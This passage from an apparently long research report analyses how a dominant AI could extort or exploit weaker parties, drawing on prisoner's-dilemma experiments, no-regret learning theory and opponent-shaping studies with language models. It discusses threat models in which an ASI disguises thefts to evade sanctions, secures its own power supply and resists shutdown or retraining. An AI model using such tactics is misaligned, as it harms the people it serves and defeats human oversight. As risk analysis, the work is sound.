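| Students not told about the computer | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin |
| Students told about the computer | No clear difference | Extortion earned more, 2.94 points to 2.26 |

Extortion came out ahead only when people both had time to learn and knew they were facing a machine. In that condition, they cooperated with the extortioner in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the study, explains why learning takes so long. Defecting always earns more points in the current round. After mutual cooperation, for instance, a student could expect 3.77 points from defecting and 2.08 from cooperating. The penalty comes a round later, because this program never cooperates with someone who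 has just defected.

Even so, the extortioner's average of 2.94 points a round was slightly less than the 3 it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. It earned more than 3 only late in the game, averaging 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. Over the whole game, the students averaged 1.70, which was 1.30 less than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Extortion beat generosity partly because many students took advantage of the generous program, earning 2.75 points while it earned 2.26. A fair but less forgiving program might have beaten both, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

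### People with power over other people

The only power the programs in these experiments had over people was persistence. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave some players the power to dismiss others. In each group, one student, the central player, played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two partners at once for 60 rounds. In 17 groups, the partners stayed the same throughout. In another 29, a third partner waited without pay, and every ten rounds the central player could replace one of the two active partners with the one waiting.

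Hilbe and colleagues counted central players as extortioners if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made cooperation profitable for those partners. Only one of the 17 central players who could not dismiss partners met this test, compared with 13 of the 29 who could. These 13 earned 27.1 cents per interaction, and their partners earned 16.1. The other 16 earned 22.1 cents, as did their partners.

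Dismissal was effective because it lowered the payoff partners could guarantee themselves. A partner who always defected could normally count on at least 10 cents a round, but one sitting out got nothing. Central players replaced partners who cooperated half the time or less in 51% of cases, and more cooperative partners in 17%. The few partners who tried to resist an extortioner soon lost their places, and many of those replaced appear to have regretted their early moves.

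The comparison between the 13 and the 16 probably overstates how much extortion earns, because compliant partners make a player both richer and more likely to be classed as an extortioner. The comparison between the two versions of the game is more reliable. Central players earned 24.3 cents when they could dismiss partners and 20.7 when they could not. Partners earned about the same per interaction in both versions, but with dismissal one of the three was always idle. Even the extortioners earned less than the 30 cents that full cooperation would have brought.

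In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) gave players equal power but offered some of them a prize for earning more than their partner. Pairs of students played 49 rounds. In some pairs, only one chosen player could win the prize, an extra €10 for earning at least 10% more than the partner, and in others either player could win it. The prize was slightly more than a typical player in those pairs earned from the whole game.

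Players cooperated in 55% of rounds when there was no prize and 35% when there was one. Ten of the 18 chosen players won the prize. The winners who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did in pairs without a prize, and earned more overall only because of the €10 prize. Their partners often defected in protest, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. An agent that cares about its lead over others, as a country or company in an AI race might, could therefore keep extorting even when this reduced its income.

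In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) examined when extortion can last without a prize or a power to dismiss. In their game, only one of the two players can earn more than the 4 points that mutual cooperation brings. The other does best by cooperating as long as the first cooperates at least a quarter of the time. Players changed partners every round. Some saw how often their new partner had cooperated in all earlier rounds, while others saw only the partner's last move.

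A partner who sees only the favoured player's last move can't tell from a defection whether that player defects a quarter of the time or always, so there is no equilibrium in which the favoured player earns more than 4 points. The results fitted this closely. When partners could see the whole record, 10 of 29 favoured players averaged more than 4 points by choosing move by move, and 17 of 29 did so by submitting a simple program in advance. When partners saw only the last move, none of the 27 favoured players did so by either method, although many tried.

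Watching a dominant agent closely may thus help a weaker party less than one would hope. It lets the weaker party punish the dominant agent for taking more than its usual share, but it also makes that share easier to sustain.

### Why extortion dies out in populations

Extortion does much worse when successful strategies spread through a population. Suppose a few extortioners with a factor of 3 enter a large population of unconditional cooperators. They average 3.73 points while the cooperators average 3, so others start to imitate them. But extortioners get only 1 point from each other, while a cooperator gets 1.91 from an extortioner. When extortioners make up four ninths of the population, both types do equally well and extortion stops spreading. Extortion does even worse against tit for tat. An extortioner and a tit-for-tat player get 1 point each when they play each other, but two tit-for-tat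 players can get 3 each.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) describes a related strategy that holds the other player's score at 2. It wins every match 2.45 to 2 against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Yet Pavlov drives it to extinction, because Pavlov players get 3 points from each other.

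Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that simulated populations that began with extortion moved towards generous strategies, which reward cooperation and punish defection only mildly. Except in very small populations, players spent more than 100 times as long near the most durable of these strategies as chance would predict. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) presents a model in which players deal only with their neighbours. In that model, extortioners could not dominate once unbending players were present, however large the extortion factor.

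These results offer little protection against a dominant AI, because extortioners die out mainly because they meet each other. Adami and Hintze note that extortion can survive if extortioners recognize and cooperate with each other, at least until others learn to imitate the signal they use for recognition. Copies of one AI might easily recognize each other and cooperate. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) reports a tournament of 204 strategies in which the most successful ones cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Very small populations also favour extortion, and there might be only a few ASIs.

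Extortioners can also avoid each other if they belong to a separate population from their victims. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled this with hosts and the microbes living in them. When the microbes adapted much faster, the hosts ended up extorting them and taking more than 90% of the surplus. The slower side won because the faster one kept adjusting to the slower side's strategy. People usually adapt more slowly than software, but this would help them only if they held to a demanding strategy together. An AI could also keep its strategy fixed while people adjusted to it.

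### From students to AI players

Much of the resistance in these experiments came from people who gave up money rather than accept a bad deal. An AI trained only to maximize its own score would have no motive to do this, so it would be close to Press and Dyson's ideal victim. The students' behavior doesn't show that such an AI would refuse. Whether AI agents learn by themselves to extort such a victim is a separate question.

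Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up some human reactions to unfairness. In *Outraged AI* (2025), GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models punished unfair divisions more often than people did and gave less weight to the cost of doing so. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), language-model agents with profiles based on real survey respondents played the ultimatum game much as people do. They offered 41 units out of 100 on average and were far more likely to reject low offers than higher ones.

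This is weak evidence about how an AI would respond to extortion in practice. The models had no income to lose, and most of those in *Outraged AI* are now old. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) points out that results of the ultimatum game are common in training data, so a model may reproduce people's usual answers in that game without tending to refuse unfair terms elsewhere. Extortion is also harder to recognize than an unfair offer in the ultimatum game, because it looks like slightly biased reciprocity and becomes apparent only over many rounds. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models differ in how much they cooperate, so results for one may not hold for another.

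A weaker party could try to exploit an AI's lack of feeling by setting up an agent to reject any deal below a certain share and giving up the ability to change that instruction. Such an agent would be more stubborn than any of the students. But its owner would have to be willing to bear the losses, and others might not accept its refusals as legitimate. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that people think an AI acting for someone has less right to reject an offer than a person does, because a machine's refusal doesn't express a moral judgement.

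The experiments are more directly relevant, and more worrying, if the dominant agent is an AI and the weaker party is human. More than half of the students who could dismiss their partners did not become extortioners, but whatever held them back might not restrain an AI. People gave in most when they knew they were playing a machine and had hundreds of rounds to learn which choices earned the most, and both conditions would probably hold for people who dealt with a dominant AI for years. They would also have more to lose by resisting. Refusing to cooperate with the extortionate programs in the 2014 experiment cost a student at most about 15 cents a round, whereas people who depended on the AI for food or energy might not survive a long refusal.

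## Exploiting an agent that learns

Press and Dyson's extortioner kept to one strategy while its victim learned. An agent that can predict how another will adapt may do better by changing its own behaviour over time. It could treat the other party well until that party learned to cooperate, then exploit that cooperation until the other party learned to withdraw it. How much the agent can gain this way depends largely on how the other party learns.

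### Free at first, expensive later

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) describes a seller who offers an item to the same buyer in every round. The item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 0.50 in a quarter and 1 in the rest, which averages 0.50. Only the buyer knows its value in a given round. A seller who always charged the same price could earn at most 0.25 a round, for instance by charging 0.25 and selling every time.

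Suppose instead that the buyer can either bid 1 or stay out, and finds out the price only after bidding. For each of the three values, it keeps a running total of what bidding has earned and bids until that total falls below zero. The seller gives the item away in the first half of the game and charges 1 in the second half. When the item is worth 0.50, the buyer gains 0.50 each time in the first half and loses 0.50 each time in the second, so it keeps bidding to the end. When the item is worth 0.25, the buyer gains 0.25 each time in the first half and loses 0.75 each time in the second, so it stops two thirds of the way through. The seller earns an average of 0.33 a round.

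By giving the buyer more bids to choose from and carefully timing good and bad periods, the seller can take nearly everything the item is worth to the buyer, without knowing how often each value occurs. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this to several buyers and finds that the seller can again take the full expected value.

A buyer that never bids more than the item is worth to it is harder to exploit but still vulnerable. The seller can accept bids of 0.50 from the start and bids of 0.25 only after the first third of the game. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps paying 0.50 until the end, because bidding 0.50 in every round so far would still have earned it more in total than bidding 0.25.

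| Seller's method | Seller's average income per round |
|---|---|
| Best fixed price | 0.25 |
| Falling price, to a buyer that never bids above its value | 0.29 |
| Free for the first half, then a price of 1 | 0.33 |
| The most profitable scheme | Almost 0.50 |

These schemes work only if the buyer has to choose before it sees the terms. A buyer that saw a price of 1 in advance would not pay it for an item worth 0.50. Online advertisers often bid without knowing the terms, since search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices. People dealing with a dominant AI could be in a similar position if they learned only afterwards what they had given up. A long record of good treatment would then be weak evidence of how the AI would treat them next, because it might have treated them well in order to exploit them later.

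### No-regret and mean-based learning

The buyer meets a common standard for learning, though it may seem foolish. An agent's regret is what its best single action would have earned over all rounds, minus what the agent actually earned. An agent is a no-regret learner if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other side does. When the item was worth 0.50, the buyer ended with nothing, but always bidding or always staying out would also have earned nothing, so its regret was zero. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers' bids on Microsoft's search engine Bing are consistent with no-regret learning.

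Many standard methods have this property. One of them, multiplicative weights, increases an action's weight when the action has a high payoff and chooses actions at random in proportion to their weights. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that with k actions and n rounds, its regret per round is at most 2√((ln k)/n) times the largest possible payoff. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 3% of the largest possible payoff.

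Multiplicative weights is also mean-based, which means that it rarely chooses an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. In a game of T rounds, a mean-based learner chooses an action with probability at most γ if that action's total is more than γT below another's, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. A planner who knows what each action would have earned so far can therefore work out what the learner will probably do next, and how long it will take to switch to another action.

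*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a game that shows how to profit from this. The first number in each cell is the planner's payoff and the second is the learner's. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants the learner to play Right when the planner plays Bottom, but the learner prefers to play Mid against Bottom. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, which is roughly what a mean-based learner does. The planner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

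| Rounds | Planner plays | Learner plays | Planner's payoff per round | Learner's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.1 |
| 501 to 550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −1 |
| 551 to 1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 |

After 500 rounds, Left has 50 points, Right has 0 and Mid has −500. Once the planner switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds, but Mid takes another 450 rounds to catch up with Right. The planner earns 2 points in each of those 450 rounds, for a total of 900. The learner ends with 0, which is the most any single action would have earned it, so it has no regret.

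### What a planner can secure

The natural benchmark for the planner is its Stackelberg value, the best payoff it can get by committing to a strategy first and letting the other side respond. In the running example, this value is 60 units, because the weaker party would do better by leaving if the dominant agent demanded more.

In the game above, the Stackelberg value is 0. If the planner commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid and the planner loses 2 points a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whether the learner plays Left or Right. The planner instead got 0.9 points a round by exploiting how the learner learned, and Deng and colleagues prove that it can get close to 1 in a long enough game. They also prove more general results, in which V is the planner's Stackelberg value.

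| Learner or game | What the planner can average in a long game |
|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner | At least about V |
| Mean-based learner with three or more actions | More than V in some games |
| No-regret learner with only two actions | No more than about V |
| No-regret learner, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss | No more than about V |
| No-swap-regret learner (explained below) | No more than about V |

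The planner can secure V by playing a slightly adjusted version of its Stackelberg strategy in every round. The adjustment makes the response it wants strictly the learner's best one. Because the planner's strategy never changes, the learner learns to give that response. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is always matched or beaten by another action or mixture of actions.

This guarantee can fail when there are several learners. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 point if they coordinate on either of two outcomes. The planner gets 1 point from the first outcome and nothing from the second. The learners can settle on the second and have no regret, because neither would have earned more by acting differently.

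The result for two actions means that a planner can't extort a no-regret learner that only chooses whether to cooperate in each round of a prisoner's dilemma. Such a learner judges its choices by what they would have earned against the moves the other player actually made. By that measure defecting is always better, so the learner comes to defect almost every time, and the planner then does best to defect too. Press and Dyson's victim could be extorted because it learned that cooperating changed the extortioner's later behavior. Learning this also left the victim better off than mutual defection would have.

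### Learning that resists manipulation

In the last 450 rounds of the example game, the learner would have earned 1 more point per round by playing Mid each time it played Right. Ordinary regret does not capture this, because it compares the learner's payoff only with what it would have earned by playing a single action throughout the game. Swap regret compares the payoff with what the learner would have earned under the best rule for replacing each of its actions with another wherever it occurred. Here that rule replaces Right with Mid, so the swap regret is 450. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret per round shrinks towards zero.

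Hartline explains that such a learner would escape exploitation because it keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it played each action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, in which Mid immediately looks better. It soon moves to Mid, and the planner loses 2 points a round instead of gaining 2.

The general proof starts with all the rounds in which the learner played a given action, and the mixture of moves the planner made in those rounds. If the learner has little swap regret, its action must have been close to a best response to that mixture, because a clearly better alternative would have meant substantial swap regret. The planner could therefore have earned about as much by committing to the same mixture from the start, which by definition earns at most the Stackelberg value.

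Low swap regret is also necessary to hold a planner to its Stackelberg value. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if a learning method can end up with swap regret of R, a planner can earn R/2 more in total than its Stackelberg value in some game. A method that can end up with 450 points of swap regret, as in the example, could therefore give a planner an extra 225 points in some game.

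A weaker party could adopt this kind of learning without understanding the dominant agent. The learners in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), for instance, know their own payoffs but need not know the planner's. A known technique also converts any no-regret method into a no-swap-regret one. But the protection has several weaknesses.

Minimising swap regret takes longer than minimising ordinary regret. Going by the regret bounds that Mansour and colleagues quote, a learner with 100 actions may need about 100 times as many rounds to reach a given average swap regret as to reach the same average ordinary regret. In more complex settings, where the learner isn't choosing from a short list, *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) notes that minimising full swap regret is computationally intractable, although efficient methods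 exist for some weaker versions.

Protection can also come very late if the learner loses little from its mistakes but the planner gains a lot from them. In an example based on one of Hartline's, the learner gets 0.01 points more from one action than from another, but the planner gets 1 point only if the learner picks the worse one. An average swap regret of just 0.005 could then give the planner 0.5 points a round, even though the planner's Stackelberg value is 0.

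If the learner has private information that changes from round to round, it needs a stronger safeguard. In the first example, when the item was worth 0.50, the buyer would have done better to act as it did when the item was worth 0.25, and stop bidding after two thirds of the game. Braverman and colleagues show that a buyer that learns from such comparisons limits the seller to about the income from the best fixed price. Mansour and colleagues prove that running a separate no-swap-regret method for each kind of private information isn't enough in general. They offer a stronger method, but its running time depends on the number of ways to assign an action to each kind of information, which is ten billion for ten actions and ten kinds of information.

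Even perfect protection of this sort only limits the planner to its Stackelberg value, which can already include a lot of extraction. In the running example, half of the 60 units is extraction. Better learning stops the planner from taking more through manipulation, but only a better outside option would lower the 60 units.

### The size of the gain and the difficulty of planning

In the example game, the planner's gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The gain is much smaller in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because there the learner's low regret directly limits what the planner can win. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) calculates how much the planner can still gain in zero-sum games against a large family of standard learning methods, including multiplicative weights.

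How much the planner can gain depends on the learning rate η, which determines how strongly the learner reacts to each result. A slow learner takes a long time to abandon bad actions, which can earn the planner an amount proportional to 1/η. A fast learner reacts so strongly that the planner can profit by alternating between strategies, which earns an amount proportional to ηT over T rounds. Ignoring constants that depend on the game, these two amounts over 10,000 rounds are 1,000 and 10 points when η is 0.001, and 10 and 1,000 points when η is 0.1. The learner does best when η is 0.01, where both amounts are 100. The planner's total gain is then on the order of √T, or about a hundredth of a point per round.

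This does little to protect a weaker party in most dealings with a dominant agent, because the two usually produce something together. Their game therefore isn't zero-sum, and the larger gains are possible.

A learner can't count on its own errors to make it unpredictable, either. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, use the example of a penalty taker who knows how the goalkeeper learns from earlier kicks. If the goalkeeper has imperfect information and reacts less strongly over time, a kicker who sticks to one strategy gains at most a fixed total, however many kicks there are. But under some conditions on how the goalkeeper responds, a kicker who keeps adjusting can gain on the order of √T over T kicks, even without seeing the goalkeeper's errors.

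Finding the best plan against a learner can be hard, which might offer the learner some protection. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that no efficient method can always get close to the best plan against a mean-based learner, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof constructs games in which finding a good plan would solve the famously hard problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two connected. The task remains hard even if the planner knows exactly how the learner works, though it is easy in zero-sum games.

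However, this result concerns the hardest games and near-optimal plans. In the example game, the planner did well by switching once, halfway through. A dominant agent needs only a profitable plan, and it might find one by experimenting on a copy of the weaker AI. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes how advice about the learner's method can make the planner's calculations easier.

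All these results assume that the learner never changes how it learns. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that exploiting others' habits undermines itself, because people, institutions and other AI systems adapt in ways that make the old patterns useless. This is a reasonable objection to plans that last for thousands of rounds. But Trivedi and colleagues also point out that developers can update an AI in days, while organisations may take months to change and laws or social norms may take years. A dominant AI could therefore find a new way to exploit people before they had adapted to the last one.

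### Training one language model to steer another

In AI research, opponent shaping means influencing how another agent learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested it with two copies of Gemma 2, a small Google language model with two billion parameters. The copies played simple games in episodes of 20 rounds, and reinforcement learning adjusted each copy to increase its own score.

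In the baseline, each model updated after every episode and treated the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. In the main experiment, one model, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, while the other still updated after each one. During those five episodes, the shaper saw a running count of all outcomes so far. The training therefore rewarded the shaper for moves that improved its later results by changing what the other model learned.

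| Game | Average payoffs without a shaper | Shaper's payoff | Other model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper began by cooperating often. It then cut back sharply, held steady at a level that kept the other model cooperating, and finally reduced its cooperation almost to nothing. If the other model started out less cooperative, the shaper cooperated for longer before exploiting it and still ended up with nearly the same score. In chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve, the shaper drove straight until the other model learned to swerve. Giving a model the extra information without the slower updates did not produce these results.

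The other model did worse than theory would predict for a no-regret learner. It could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma and, by choosing at random, an average of 0 in matching pennies, but it got 0.10 and −0.99. Ordinary training evidently doesn't provide the basic protection that the theorems assume, at least over a few hundred updates. Longer training might have let the model recover.

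Shaping can also help both sides, as it did in the stag hunt. Each player can hunt a stag, which gives a high reward only if both do it, or a hare, which gives a smaller but safe reward. Without a shaper, 90% of the pairs settled for hares, but with one, all of them learned to hunt stags. The shaper had no reason to exploit the other model, because the same outcome was best for both. Shaping increased the shaper's own reward, so whether the other model benefited depended on how far their interests agreed.

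These experiments used one small model and games with two choices, and the players did not talk to each other. They show that a language model can learn to steer another's training, but give little evidence of how well current models would do it or resist it. Steering also requires the other model to keep training on the two models' interactions, which many deployed models don't do.

### When both sides can extort

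An AI can adapt without further training by using what has happened so far in a conversation or game. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of adaptation also leaves an agent open to extortion. Its agents were small neural networks that played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, in which mutual cooperation scored 1 point a round and mutual defection scored 0.

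They first trained an agent against many simple opponents, each with its own randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. The agent was not told which opponent it was facing, but it learned to work this out during the game and switch to the best response.

Weis and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. It averaged about 0.9 points a round with one training method, slightly less than it would have scored through mutual cooperation, and about 1.25 with another.

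Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and training reinforced the change from one game to the next, until the two mostly cooperated. Unlike two of Press and Dyson's fixed extortioners, which get stuck in mutual defection, these agents adapted to each other. The result was less reliable with the second training method, because some pairs later fell back into defection.

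The same process can happen without separate stages. Weis and colleagues trained agents that played half of their games against each other and half against the simple opponents, and these agents also learned to cooperate. When the agents played only each other, they ended in mutual defection, because they had no need to learn how to adapt to different opponents. They also ended in mutual defection when the researchers told them at the start of each game whom they were facing, because they no longer had to work out the other's strategy from its behaviour, so neither could influence the other in this way.

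Weis and colleagues think this is a promising route to cooperation between AI systems, because large language models already learn from varied data and adapt to what they see. The frozen agent is a more worrying precedent for weaker parties, because it adapted sensibly to whatever it met, and an opponent that had trained against it used this to take more than an equal share. People dealing with a dominant AI would be in much the same position if it could study how they respond and they could not study the AI in the same way.

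Learning to extort in return would help the weaker party only if the dominant agent also adapted to the weaker party's behavior. A dominant agent could avoid being extorted by fixing its strategy in advance or by adapting only to agents as capable as itself. In the second case, two powerful AIs might learn to cooperate with each other while both continued to extort everyone else.

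## Punishment and reputation

A shop that cheats a customer may be sued, and it may lose business from other people who hear about it. The lawsuit is punishment, which requires that the victim, or someone enforcing the victim's rights, can still hurt the offender. The lost business is damage to reputation, which comes from people the shop never harmed. Reputation could therefore protect even a powerless victim, provided that others who have something to offer the offender learn what it did.

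Students punished the extortionate programs by withholding cooperation. A government that can seize assets or cut off power can punish more severely.

### When a threat is credible

Thompson starts with an ASI that governments can still penalise. The ASI wants zinc that humans own and can either buy or steal it. If it steals the zinc, humans can either let the theft stand or take the zinc back and impose a sanction, such as a fine, a limit on electricity or computing power, or the loss of a deposit. The payoffs below are illustrative.

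| What happens | ASI's payoff | Humans' payoff if sanctions are cheap | Humans' payoff if sanctions are expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ASI buys the zinc | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| It steals and humans do nothing | 50 | −40 | −40 |
| It steals and humans sanction it | −30 | −25 | −60 |

If humans lose 25 by imposing sanctions and 40 by doing nothing, they will impose them. The ASI foresees this and buys the zinc. If imposing sanctions would instead make humans lose 60, they would do better to give in and lose 40. Their threat is then no longer credible, so the ASI steals the zinc, even though the sanctions would hurt it just as much as before.

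An ASI that could choose how much to steal could keep the damage just below what humans would have to spend to stop it. If sanctions took only 25 units, it could do 24 units of damage. Thompson accepts that humanity might tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. But with a discount factor of 0.9, losing 24 units every year is as bad as losing 240 today, so it would be worth spending 25 once if that made the ASI stop.

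The threat also works only if humans notice the theft. In the example, the ASI does better by buying than by stealing only if its chance of being caught is above 37.5%. A penalty of 250 instead of 30 would lower that threshold to 10%, but a very capable AI might disguise its thefts so well that even a harsh penalty would not deter it.

If an ASI can evade or undo any penalty, humans who tried to punish it would lose both the zinc and the resources they used in trying. Thompson therefore relies on sanctions only for a moderately powerful ASI. Humans could make their threats more credible by keeping control of things the ASI needs, such as its electricity, because they might lose little by cutting these off. But that control also gives the ASI a reason to secure its own supply before it starts stealing.

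### Punishment between strong and weak players

Thompson's model assumes that the threatened party responds only to the expected penalty, but people often respond to punishment differently. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), 120 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which they could punish each other after each round. The punisher always lost 1 point, while the other player lost 4 points if the punisher was strong and 1 if the punisher was weak. Each person played 50 rounds with a partner of equal strength and 50 with one who was stronger or weaker. Players could also sit out a round.

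Defecting against a cooperative partner earned 3 points, while mutual cooperation earned 1. Punishment by a weak player reduced the defector's score to 2, still more than cooperation would have earned, while punishment by a strong player reduced it to −1. The table shows how often players who had defected against a cooperative partner cooperated in the next round.

| Who defected | Partner | Cooperated next if not punished | Cooperated next if punished |
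|---|---|---|---|
| Weak player | Weak or strong | 43% | 35% |
| Strong player | Weak | 59% | 61% |
| Strong player | Strong | 71% | 22% |

Punishment had a clear effect only between two strong players, where it made cooperation less likely. Players sometimes retaliated against strong punishers but never against weak ones. A partner's cooperation did encourage defectors to cooperate. They switched in 48% of cases if their partner had cooperated and in 10% if their partner had defected too.

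Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016), in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, then let players choose how much to cooperate, in case the earlier all-or-nothing choice had hidden an effect. Strong players could now take 6 points instead of 4. Punishment still did not make people cooperate more in the next round, and it again provoked retaliation.

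The threat of punishment may have worked better than punishment itself. In both experiments, people cooperated more with strong partners than with weak ones. In the first, weak players cooperated in 77% of rounds with a strong partner and 70% with a weak one, while strong players cooperated in 84% and 78%, respectively. Weaker parties would therefore be treated somewhat worse because they are less able to retaliate. Strong players still cooperated often with weak ones, but this is only slightly reassuring because the weak players could defect as effectively as the strong ones, which weaker parties facing a dominant AI might not be able to do.

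The stakes were also low, and players could not increase the punishment if a partner kept defecting. In the second experiment, defectors finished the round ahead of their partners even after the heaviest fine. Larger penalties might have worked, and Bone and colleagues expect punishment to be more effective when several people punish together or when an accepted authority does it.

### Growing power and the commitment problem

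A threat that is credible today may not be credible next year if the other side is growing stronger. Both sides can foresee this, so the weakening side may attack while it still has a chance. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this a commitment problem because the side gaining power can't bind itself to honour a deal later. He gives it as one reason rational states fight, even though war destroys things that both sides could have shared.

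Suppose humanity and an AI divide 100 units a year. The AI would have a 20% chance of winning a war now and a 60% chance from next year on. The winner would get all 100 units every year, humanity would lose the equivalent of 100 units by fighting, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, which makes 100 units every year worth 1,000 units today. If humanity fights now, it can expect 80% of 1,000 units, minus 100, which is 700.

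If humanity waits, the AI can demand 70 units a year from next year on. Humanity would then accept the remaining 30 a year, because that is worth 300 units, the same as a war would bring. Even if the AI gave humanity all 100 units this year, waiting would be worth 100 + 0.9 × 300 = 370 units, so humanity does better by attacking now.

A permanent payment of 75 units a year would suit both sides better than this war. It would be worth 750 to humanity and would leave the AI with 250, while the AI can expect less than 200 from fighting now. But once the AI was stronger, nothing would stop it from demanding more. In general, the weakening side attacks if

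δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, δ is the discount factor, and c is the weakening side's cost of war, measured in years of the whole income. In the example, the left side is 0.34 and the right side is 0.01.

According to Fearon, the weakening side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. This can happen even if it does not fear being attacked and neither side misjudges the other's strength or motives.

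A slower rise can avoid war. With the same numbers, humanity would accept the AI's chances rising from 20% to about 23% in one year, if the AI left it everything in the meantime. Yearly increases of the same proportion could take the AI to 60% in nine years without giving humanity a reason to attack. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities for this reason. Fearon notes that a rising state may likewise gain by giving up some of its new strength. Once the AI reached 60%, though, it could still take 70 units a year, so protecting humanity from those terms would require a lasting limit.

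An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead victim can't retaliate. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning from 30% to 70%, no division of a 100-unit prize is stable unless the two sides' combined losses from war would be at least 40 units. Cyberattacks that disabled the other side's defences could create such an advantage. Powell (2006) shows that much the same mechanism causes both this problem and the problem of growing power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to states and finds a significant risk that one would attack to stop another from developing ASI.

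### Property and contract rights for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law could make peace between humans and AIs more attractive. They focus on AIs of roughly human ability that are at least partly misaligned, and treat humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. Humans could attack by shutting an AI down or retraining it, and AIs could attack by doing anything that prevents humans from pursuing their goals. Each side would try to disable the other permanently, because a partial attack would invite a counterattack.

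Today an AI is its developer's property, and the developer gains by replacing a system that shares 40% of the developer's goals with one that shares 80%. The AI therefore has a reason to resist being replaced. It also has a reason to act against people in general, because governments would help the developer. The developer gets most of the benefit of shutting the AI down, while everyone shares the risk that it will fight back. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the two sides are probably in a prisoner's dilemma. The table uses this report's usual payoffs, then adds future trade worth 10 points to each side if neither attacks.

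| What the two sides do | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3 each | 13 each |
| Only one attacks | 5 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

With trade, attacking a peaceful partner yields 5 points instead of 13. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might, for instance, provide a cancer treatment in return for computing power. Courts could enforce many small bargains like this one, but not a treaty in which humans and AIs promised never to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue.

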